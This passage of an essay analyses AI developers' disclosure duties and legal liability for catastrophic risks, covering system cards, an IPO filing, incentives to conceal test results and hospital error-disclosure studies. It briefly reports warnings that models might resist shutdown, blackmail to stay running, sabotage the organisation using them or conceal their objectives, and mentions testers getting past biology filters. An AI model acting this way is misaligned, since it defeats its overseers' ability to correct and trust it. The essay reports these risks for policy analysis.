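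A better disclosure deadline would run from when any employee has good reason to believe that a model has affected someone outside the company. The developer would tell the people affected within a few days, even if it was unsure what had happened, and tell the public once publicity no longer exposed those people to further attack. A court should give a developer little credit for confirming an incident only after a journalist called, because by then the developer had already chosen to stay silent.

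### An uncertain finding about biology

Suppose a developer, before releasing a model, recruits 40 volunteers with no laboratory training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Half use the model with its filters off, and half use only a search engine. Virologists judge that 6 of the 20 with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

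The company's staff disagree about what this result means. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 12 percent of the time. Planning a procedure is also easier than carrying it out. But the volunteers had only one afternoon, and a real attacker could spend months.

The company doesn't have to settle this argument before telling anyone. It should tell the people who can help settle it first.

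| When | Whom it tells | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Within days of the result | Government biosecurity specialists and a government AI testing institute | The full results, the test materials, the staff's disagreement and the planned release date |
| Within two weeks | Vetted outside biologists, who agree to keep the details secret but may publish their overall conclusion | Enough to repeat the trial with more people and to attack the filters |
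| Before release | Other frontier developers with adequate security | The overall result, how to run a similar test and which kinds of safeguard worked |
| Before they get access | Businesses that will connect the model to laboratory software | Which functions to leave off, what the filters may miss and whom to call about a suspicious user |
| No later than release | The public | The danger, the evidence, the doubts and the remaining risk |

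These deadlines are only suggestions. It matters more that officials hear about the risk while the company can still postpone the release. If outside testers keep getting past the filters, the company should postpone it, because no public statement would make up for weak filters.

If the filters hold up reasonably well, the public statement could read:

> Six of 20 volunteers without laboratory training successfully planned a biological procedure with our model, compared with two of 20 with a search engine. We used a harmless procedure in place of a dangerous one. The groups were small and the difference may be due to chance, but we are treating it as real. We have added filters. Outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get around them and succeeded twice. We have fixed both weaknesses and expect there are others. We have given government specialists the details we left out here, and we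 will publish the results of a larger trial by 1 June.

The company's lawyers might prefer to write that the model "may provide some assistance with biological tasks, consistent with other publicly available tools". That sentence is too vague to help anyone prepare. It is also misleading, because in the company's test, volunteers who used the model did better than those who used a publicly available tool.

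The company should publish the honest version by the release date, even if the evidence is incomplete. Someone else at the company might propose waiting until after the larger trial, when the numbers will be firmer. But if the model is released before then, a biotechnology firm could connect the model to its equipment without knowing which functions to turn off, and officials would lose their chance to object.

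A third draft might name the dangerous organism, list the steps at which volunteers went wrong and how the model corrected them, and quote the two requests that defeated the filters. Scientists could check this version most thoroughly. But an attacker would learn which steps need the most help and how to ask for it, and the two requests might still work on a competitor's model. The outside biologists can check the same material in private, so the company gains very little by publishing it.

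## The legal weight of voluntary safety reports

Frontier developers published safety frameworks and system cards for years before any American law required them to. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Anything they publish beyond that is voluntary, including most of the detail in a long system card.

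Frontier developers also publish documents that no state requires, such as risk reports, which each examine one danger at length. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, examines the danger that a model will secretly undermine the organisation using it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published incident reports about intrusions that probably fell outside California's reporting duty because they injured nobody.

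No regulator approves voluntary safety reports, and a company that publishes none often breaks no law. But once a company publishes them, others can use them against it.

### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers had added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index covers much besides critical risk, so a company can earn points for describing its training data while disclosing little about pandemic risk.

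The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index focuses more on catastrophic risks. For its December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable systems. The grades reflect both what companies disclose and how well the experts think the companies behave. The institute campaigns for strict liability.

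Both sets of scores predate the incidents of 2026. They would also be weak evidence in court, because a jury has to decide whether a company was careful with one particular model.

### What Anthropic's system cards admit

In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

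Anthropic had changed that threshold shortly before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the earlier version described models that could significantly help threat actors, while the new one describes only models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind world-leading specialists have. Mowshowitz considers this a weakening because it assumes that a shortage of such experts is the only thing holding attackers back. He also notes that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

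Under the old wording, the finding about Mythos 5 looks much closer to crossing the threshold, though a company may have good reason to rewrite one it set before it understood the danger. After an attack, the victims' lawyer could show a jury that the company had found the model could give attackers significant help, and had recently stopped treating significant help as enough to qualify. The word "clarification" would make this worse for Anthropic, since it implies that the threshold had always meant the same thing.

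The cards also show how much safety depends on who can use which version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. To judge the danger, a reader therefore needs to know how well those safeguards work and how Anthropic decides who can use Mythos.

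Some conclusions in safety reports rest on earlier documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk", where alignment risk means the risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions. The comparison saves a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. "Very low" is also hard to use as a measure, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic might seem very low to an engineer but much too high to a health minister.

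A single word can change what a company has promised. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first described an earlier Anthropic commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. In a dated changelog entry, Anthropic corrected the phrase to "all future frontier models", which matched the original promise.

### Evidence of what the company knew

Courts normally exclude an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. American courts make an exception when one side offers the other side's own statement, so victims could read the finding about Mythos 5 to the jury.

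The company can't use the same exception itself. If Anthropic wanted to prove that its filters worked, it generally could not just read out the favorable part of its system card. It would have to call the people who ran the tests or persuade the judge that the card counted as a routine business record. It could more easily use the card to show that it had given a warning, since that depends only on what the card contained.

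Statements by staff can count too, because the federal rules treat an employee's statement about their own area of work as the employer's. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI, a news site. Anthropic would presumably reply that Hubinger was giving a personal opinion. It would have more trouble making that argument about its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

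These estimates are dramatic but have little use as evidence. If an attacker used a model to poison a reservoir, Amodei's view of the odds of extinction would be almost no evidence of whether the company had tested the model on that kind of request. A judge can exclude evidence that is likely to inflame a jury much more than inform it. Test results on water systems would do more damage to the company's case.

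General warnings may still help plaintiffs who accuse the whole industry. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The groups would still need to show a legally recognised injury, and a warning about a future catastrophe doesn't establish one.

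Suppose a developer publishes an incident report after an attack, explaining that its filter missed requests in Finnish and that it has since fixed this. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a company was careless, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But many courts admit a company's investigation of what went wrong. The victims might not be able to use the fix as evidence, though they could probably use the explanation of how the old filter failed.

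### Industry custom and reasonable care

In March 1928 two tugboats lost barges full of coal in a gale off New Jersey. The crews would have heard a storm warning if they had had working radio receivers, but most tug owners did not provide radios. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

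*Catastrophic Liability* builds on this case, in which a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. It argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Among other actions, NIST suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. In 2023, leading companies also promised the White House to share information about dangerous capabilities, and the text of that promise mentions the NIST framework.

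The paper goes too far in concluding that many AI companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care because they seem to have no such plan. NIST offers its framework as voluntary guidance, and a jury might decide that a company had controlled the risk in some other way. Liability would also require harm that a plan would have prevented. The paper's evidence that companies lack plans dates from 2024, before several of them paused training in 2026. Still, a company that had publicly endorsed the framework would find it awkward to tell a jury that the framework was unreasonable.

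Custom is harder to identify among half a dozen companies than among thousands of tug owners. If four of five comparable developers published that they hire outside biologists to attack their filters, the fifth would have to explain why it did not. If only one did, the victims could still argue, as in the tugboat case, that the precaution was cheap compared with the harm. The companies' published reports would be the main evidence on both points, since outsiders rarely see how the work is done.

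Juries can often hear that a company broke its own policy, but courts usually refuse to treat that policy as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company that promised ten safety tests and ran nine could fare worse in court than a competitor that promised two and ran both.

A promise can create a legal duty if people rely on it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who takes on a task that protects others must do it with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if people have relied on them. Suppose a developer announces that it will alert companies that make synthetic DNA whenever a user seems to be designing a pathogen. The DNA companies cut back their own checks, the developer stops sending alerts without telling them, and an attacker gets the DNA. The victims would have a good argument that the developer owed them the care it had promised. A statement that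 the company is "committed to responsible AI" would do little to support their case, because nobody could have changed their behaviour because of it.

### Does documentation lower liability?

*Catastrophic Liability* also claims that thorough safety documentation lowers liability for responsible developers, citing industries with longer experience of serious risks. In one study of nuclear security, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. In aviation, makers of flight software must document and trace their work so that regulators can audit it, and the paper argues that this has reduced uncertainty about who is liable.

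The comparisons with nuclear power and aviation support less than the paper suggests. Congress capped the American nuclear industry's liability by statute, and regulators inspect its reactors. Aviation regulators can refuse to approve software with inadequate records. Neither industry shows what happens when a company writes a report about itself that nobody has to approve. The paper also recommends that legislators cap liability for developers who obtain safety certification, which would be less necessary if documentation alone were enough to limit their liability.

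The paper also undercuts its own claim by warning that when companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to standards, they strengthen the case for holding them to those standards and may expose themselves to negligence suits.

Safety records can reduce one company's liability and increase another's. Two developers might have models that help with similar attacks, each doing $1 billion of harm. The first company's records show that testers broke its filters, engineers repaired them, and managers delayed the release until a second round of tests went well. The second company's records show that testers broke the filters and a manager approved the release anyway. Without records, a jury might have a 40 percent chance of finding either company careless, so each would expect to pay $400 million. With them, the first company's chance of losing might fall to 20 percent, reducing its expected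 damages by $200 million, while the second's might rise to 90 percent, adding $500 million.

Real companies are rarely so easy to tell apart. A careful developer might record 50 worries before a release, investigate 45 and reasonably dismiss the other five as unlikely. If one of those five leads to a disaster, the note about it will look damning, and the jury may pay little attention to the 45 investigations. The benefit to responsible developers is therefore smaller and less certain than the paper implies, though it still exists.

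Most of that benefit comes from keeping records rather than publishing them, because a company can show a jury its internal test results whether or not the public has seen them. Publishing does establish when the company wrote its reasons, so nobody can accuse it of writing them after the attack, but it also gives victims some of their evidence before they file a lawsuit.

### Promises to consumers

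If a company makes a safety promise and breaks it, the promise may have been deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under the agency's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and it concerns something that would affect their choices. The agency presumes that a company's express claims about its product meet the second condition.

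The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company may have had no legal duty to promise that it would delete users' messages, but once it made the promise, it could not mislead people about whether it was deleting them. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that advertised constant monitoring for weapons requests but had turned it off.

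On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The confirmation alone does not show that any company deceived anyone.

A case about critical risk would be harder than one about privacy. Someone who pays for a chatbot cares who reads their messages, but may never have considered whether it could help a stranger make a virus, so the company could argue that its statement about viruses did not affect anybody's decision to subscribe. A hospital or bank choosing a model might care much more about such a statement.

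The remedies are also limited. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the agency's main ways of recovering money for consumers. Private citizens cannot sue under the federal act.

State consumer laws fill part of the gap, and the state lawsuits against OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 rely on them. Many states also let consumers sue, but in California a person suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Someone who subscribed because of a false safety claim might get the subscription fee back, but someone who caught an engineered virus and had never heard of the company would need a tort claim. California's SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk whether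 or not any consumer relied on them.

### Statements to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the main risks of the investment, which American regulations call risk factors. They have a lot of freedom in how they write these descriptions, which are meant for investors. For example, a risk factor about a pandemic explains how the pandemic could reduce the value of the shares, but need not tell a hospital how to prepare.

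In October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document that investors receive before an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

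The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Some of the more specific warnings would interest a plaintiff more:

- Models might resist being shut down, or use blackmail to stay in operation, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions (Nolan quotes this passage).
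- Models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.
- Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. People could get around those safeguards, or somebody could switch them off by accident.
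- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The second warning would be especially awkward for a company in a negligence suit, because a jury may expect a larger margin for error from a company that knows its measurements are becoming less reliable. The insurance warning supports doubts that lawsuits alone can deal with catastrophes.

Critics think the filing is too mild. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question in September of how the lawyers for Anthropic's and OpenAI's offerings would turn employees' fears into a risk factor. The filing's "could" is a weak word for a danger whose probability Anthropic's chief executive puts at 10 percent or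 more. An investor might argue that the filing should have included his estimate, and the company might answer that a personal guess based on no agreed method would mislead people more than inform them.

The law is stricter about a registration statement than about a system card. If one contains a materially false statement, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or was careless. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

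Companies have more latitude when they state opinions than when they state facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. "We believe our safeguards are effective" would be a risky statement in a filing that didn't mention that testers had beaten the safeguards the week before.

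A company can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court let such lawsuits by investors proceed against Google's parent company in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake with its models' intrusions into other organisations' systems. Its filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

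Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has protected many statements about the future from private lawsuits. Suppose a listed company predicts that its next model will be safe to release by June, and the prediction turns out to be wrong. Investors generally can't sue over it if the company labelled it as forward-looking and named the important things that could prove it wrong. These warnings have to be meaningful, so a general remark that "unforeseen problems may arise" would not be enough. Even without meaningful warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the prediction was false.

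Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statutory protection for predictions, so Anthropic could not rely on it for predictions in its IPO prospectus. Courts do apply a similar doctrine of their own to IPOs, under which specific warnings can keep a prediction from misleading a reasonable investor. Neither rule protects a false statement about the present, such as a claim that every model has passed a test when no one ran the test.

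Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering price limits what buyers can recover under the 1933 act. If someone paid $111.50 on the first day and the shares were worth $50 when they sued, they could recover at most $33 of their $61.50 loss per share. The company's total exposure on those shares would be about $81 billion.

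Buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about Slack. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Open-market buyers may be unable to tell whether they got an employee's share or a newly registered one.

None of this money would go to people injured in an attack. But if a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its victims' claims would rank above those of shareholders and of investors who said the filing had misled them. The filing might help the victims most as evidence, because senior people signed it and lawyers checked it line by line.

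### Promises a company can withdraw

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new version. The previous version had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also began publishing regular risk reports, promising the public more information while giving up its firmest commitment about how it would act.

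One argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the public may be no safer. But a safety promise that lapses when competition is close may not hold when people need it most.

The public probably could not have stopped Anthropic from making the change. A published policy is not normally a contract with everyone who reads it, since readers give nothing in return, and SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it explains why. But the change would not excuse any earlier breach of the old promise, and victims of a later disaster could use that promise in court to show that the company had once thought a pause was feasible.

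By late May the policy had reached version 3.3, which contained the new weapons threshold. A plaintiff would have to work out which version applied when the company decided to release the model.

Joint promises can be just as easy to abandon. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. A company would owe no penalty just for ignoring it.

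The accord could still affect a negligence case, as *Catastrophic Liability* suggests the 2023 promises could. When six leading companies agree that a careful developer has an outside auditor, a jury may wonder why one of them never hired an auditor. A signatory that falsely told customers it was complying could also face a deception claim.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds firmer than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as committing Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but to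 a slower pace only if the whole industry agrees.

Investors might point to the difference if the company later rushed out a model that caused a disaster and its shares collapsed. Courts often dismiss broad assurances as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, and "as long as is necessary" leaves the company to decide what is necessary. The claim would be stronger if internal messages showed that, when Amodei spoke, managers had already set a release date to meet a revenue target.

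Anthropic's most durable promise may be in its corporate charter. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Changing that purpose takes a shareholder vote, though the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Delaware law, which governs the charter, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, the threshold was about 24,000 shares. People injured by one of Anthropic's models could not bring such a suit unless they owned that much stock.

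## Does liability make developers disclose or conceal?

Supporters of immunity expect companies to disclose more if the law removes the threat of lawsuits, while supporters of extra liability expect them to disclose more if silence increases their liability. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on frontier AI developers. The best evidence comes from hospitals, factories and airlines.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

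Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of damages gives a company a reason not to test its products for danger. If its staff come across worrying evidence anyway, the company has a reason not to weigh it carefully, investigate further or tell anyone. Market pressure causes some of this reluctance, because bad results embarrass a company and attract scrutiny, but lawsuits add to it. A record of testing can help the company in court, but it can also help victims prove that the product caused their injuries and win punitive damages.

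The same problem arises in cases about toxic substances. A chemical company could pay for a study of whether its solvent causes liver cancer. Finding no link would give the company some reassurance, but finding one would give customers with liver cancer the evidence they were missing. In 1997 the law professor Margaret Berger, whom Ramakrishnan cites, explained why a company might rationally decide not to run such a study. She proposed that victims should no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their illness, and that companies should be liable for failing to investigate risks and share what they learned. The drawback is that a company might have to pay people whose illness had some other cause.

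Ramakrishnan thinks the reluctance may be stronger in AI, because regulators can make car and chemical manufacturers test their products or report dangers, and he finds no comparable system for AI. That overstates the difference a little, given California's disclosure law, though a company there can still avoid a test whose result it fears. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't claim that they care only about money.

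Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial remedy for concealment. A company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. But evidence that it behaved badly can still bring punitive damages and persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, though compensation for the remaining losses may be too small to make companies careful.

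Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more dangerous to the developer. In a negligence case, victims who prove that a model contributed to an attack must still prove that its developer was careless, but under strict liability they have nearly won. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it, but if attackers can run their own copies, the victims may never find out which model was involved. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier.

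Under a negligence rule, a jury could decide that releasing the weights was itself careless, which gives the company a reason not to release them. Ramakrishnan says that no such reason exists under strict liability. This is slightly overstated, because a strictly liable company would still expect to pay more if the riskier release led to more attacks that victims could trace.

He concludes that a developer has more reason to hide its test results under a negligence rule, because they show what it knew, and more reason to avoid keeping usage logs under strict liability, because they show what its model did. For critical risks, test results probably matter more, since they can be used to warn people before anyone gets hurt.

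### How lawsuits bring information out

People who sue for negligence have to find out which tests the company ran, what its staff warned about and what managers decided, and they can use discovery to get the documents. Ramakrishnan cites research by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira suggesting that negligence suits bring out more of this information than strict liability would, because victims who don't have to prove fault have less reason to look for it. He also cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, and several studies in which the damage a lawsuit did to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay.

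The suits against OpenAI are an early example. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time. According to Ramakrishnan, many later complaints make similar allegations. First County Bank's suit also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

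These are allegations, and OpenAI says its testing was thorough. Some of this was also public before the lawsuits. In July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued, The Washington Post reported the one-week testing period. In this case employees and journalists got the information out first, and the lawsuits made it harder for the company to ignore.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines also shows how disclosure can help a defendant. The company cited its published safety scorecard as evidence that GPT-4o passed its tests. A developer that expects to use this defense has some reason to run tests and publish the results. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following the best practices for testing may save the company from ruin. Under strict liability they couldn't make that argument, so managers might listen to them less.

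Lawsuits would come too late for the victims of a pandemic, but they could help if a smaller incident came first. If a dozen people sued after an attacker used a model to poison a reservoir, discovery might reveal that the company's filters failed on a whole class of requests, including more dangerous ones. But companies can often settle before trial and keep their documents confidential. They can also prepare for discovery by telling staff to discuss worrying results in person rather than in writing.

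Making lawsuits easier to win may also reduce how much the public learns from them. If juries could infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes, victims would have less need to search the company's files. He accepts this because he thinks it would be wrong to make someone with a good claim spend more on lawyers for the public's benefit, and because he expects the chance of punitive damages to keep plaintiffs looking for evidence of serious wrongdoing. Some plaintiffs, though, would surely settle early and stop looking.

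Both arguments could be right. A company that fears being sued could volunteer less information before an accident, then have to reveal more in a lawsuit afterwards.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional and only show how the incentives work. Suppose a developer finds a weakness in its model that could lead to $2 billion of damage.

If the company discloses the weakness, other people can prepare, and the chance of the damage is 1 percent. Victims would have an 80 percent chance of holding the company liable, partly because they could use its own report. Disclosure also costs $10 million in staff time and lost business. If the company says nothing, the chance of the damage is 2 percent, but victims would have only a 30 percent chance of holding it liable.

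The expected harm after disclosure is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million. The company expects to pay 80 percent of that, or $16 million, plus $10 million for disclosure, for a total of $26 million. If it conceals the weakness, the expected harm is $40 million and the company expects to pay 30 percent of it, or $12 million. A company that cares only about money will therefore stay silent, even though disclosure would prevent $20 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million.

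A legislature could change that decision by making companies that disclose immune, or by tripling the damages for companies that conceal.

| Rule | Company's cost if it discloses | Company's cost if it conceals | What it does | Expected harm | What victims recover on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $26 million | $12 million | Conceals | $40 million | $12 million |
| Immunity for disclosure | $10 million | $12 million | Discloses | $20 million | Nothing |
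| Triple damages for concealment | $26 million | $36 million | Discloses | $20 million | $16 million |

Victims fare better under immunity than under ordinary liability, even though they recover nothing. With immunity, the whole $20 million of expected harm goes uncompensated. Under ordinary liability, the company would have concealed the weakness, and $28 million would have gone uncompensated. Tripling the damages is much better for victims, because only $4 million goes uncompensated.

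Immunity also makes disclosure only slightly cheaper than concealment here. If a worried customer cancelled a contract and disclosure cost $15 million, the company would do better to conceal the weakness and risk the lawsuits. With triple damages, it would still do better to disclose, because disclosure would cost $31 million and concealment $36 million.

### How the results can change

Limited assets can make either rule ineffective. Suppose the company has only $500 million. It can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so concealing the weakness costs it $3 million on average. Even with immunity, disclosure would cost it more, at $10 million. Tripling the damages would not raise the cost of concealment, because the company couldn't pay even the ordinary award.

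The leading developers have far more than $500 million, but a larger catastrophe would exhaust their assets too. Suppose the damage would be $2 trillion and the company has $200 billion. Concealment now costs it $1.2 billion on average and disclosure about $1.6 billion, so it conceals, and triple damages again make no difference. Immunity, however, would let the company avoid a $1.2 billion expected loss by spending $10 million. This is the strongest argument for immunity that the example offers, since immunity can still influence a company that has no more money to lose. Victims would bear $20 billion of expected harm without compensation, although they would bear even more if the company stayed silent.

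That argument depends on the company publishing something useful. In the example of a $2 billion harm, if the company can earn immunity with a perfunctory report that costs $1 million and helps nobody prepare, it will choose that report. The chance of damage will stay at 2 percent, so the victims will face $40 million of expected harm and recover nothing, whereas under ordinary liability they would recover $12 million on average. SB 3444 carried this risk because its reporting requirements were so weak.

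A company could also avoid triple damages by publishing a perfunctory report if courts accepted it as disclosure. If the victims' chance of winning stayed at 30 percent, the company would expect to pay $13 million, half the cost of disclosing honestly. But the victims would keep their ordinary claims, so a weak definition of disclosure does less harm under this rule than under immunity.

The example also assumes that the company already knows about the weakness. If it had never tested for it, victims would have no worrying test result to find, and their chance of winning might be 20 percent. Not testing would then cost the company $8 million on average, less than disclosure costs even with immunity. Triple damages for concealment wouldn't apply, because the company would have nothing to conceal. Even if the law also tripled damages for failing to test, not testing would cost $24 million,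 still slightly less than testing and disclosing. Ramakrishnan's proposed damages for companies that don't employ independent investigators address this problem, but the example also supports his view that the law should simply require the investigation.

A large enough fine for silence could also change the result. In the original example, the company saves $14 million by concealing the weakness, so a $60 million fine would persuade it to disclose if it had at least a one-in-four chance of being caught.

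### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Doctors have long worried that admitting a mistake will get them sued. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating possible errors, telling patients what it found and offering compensation when it was at fault. When it found no error, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007, before and after a hospital began a program of disclosing medical errors. Patients' claims and the hospital's liability costs both fell after the program began.

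| Measure | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs, as a share of the hospital's revenue, fell by about 59 percent. The programme may not have caused all of these improvements, because the study had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years it covered. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that the hospital disclosed its errors without increasing its claims and costs.

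The Michigan system also had unusual advantages. It employed its doctors, owned its insurer and usually settled in its own name, so the national database of malpractice payments rarely listed an individual doctor. An independent surgeon might have been less willing to admit a mistake.

A later study of digestive-disease patients in the same health system found 38 claims before the programme and 28 after it, according to Medical Economics, even though the later period had far more patients. The rate fell from about 16 to about 7 claims per 100,000 visits, and the average liability per claim fell from $167,309 to $81,107.

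A later study of similar programmes elsewhere, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), found that 91 percent of the incidents hospitals handled this way did not qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did qualify was $75,000, and only 5 percent of all the incidents led to claims or lawsuits.

A more careful study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no programme. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs. Other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the four hospitals did worse. These results are much weaker than Michigan's, which suggests that something besides disclosure explains part of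 Michigan's improvement.

Even the more modest finding is disputed. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz say the analysis contains three serious statistical flaws. Four of the original researchers defended their methods in Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues' *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023).

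The hospital studies measured claims and costs, not how many errors the hospitals disclosed, so they can't show directly whether liability discourages disclosure. They suggest that a company may overestimate how much disclosure will cost it. They provide little support for immunity from liability, because the hospitals offered to pay the patients they had harmed.

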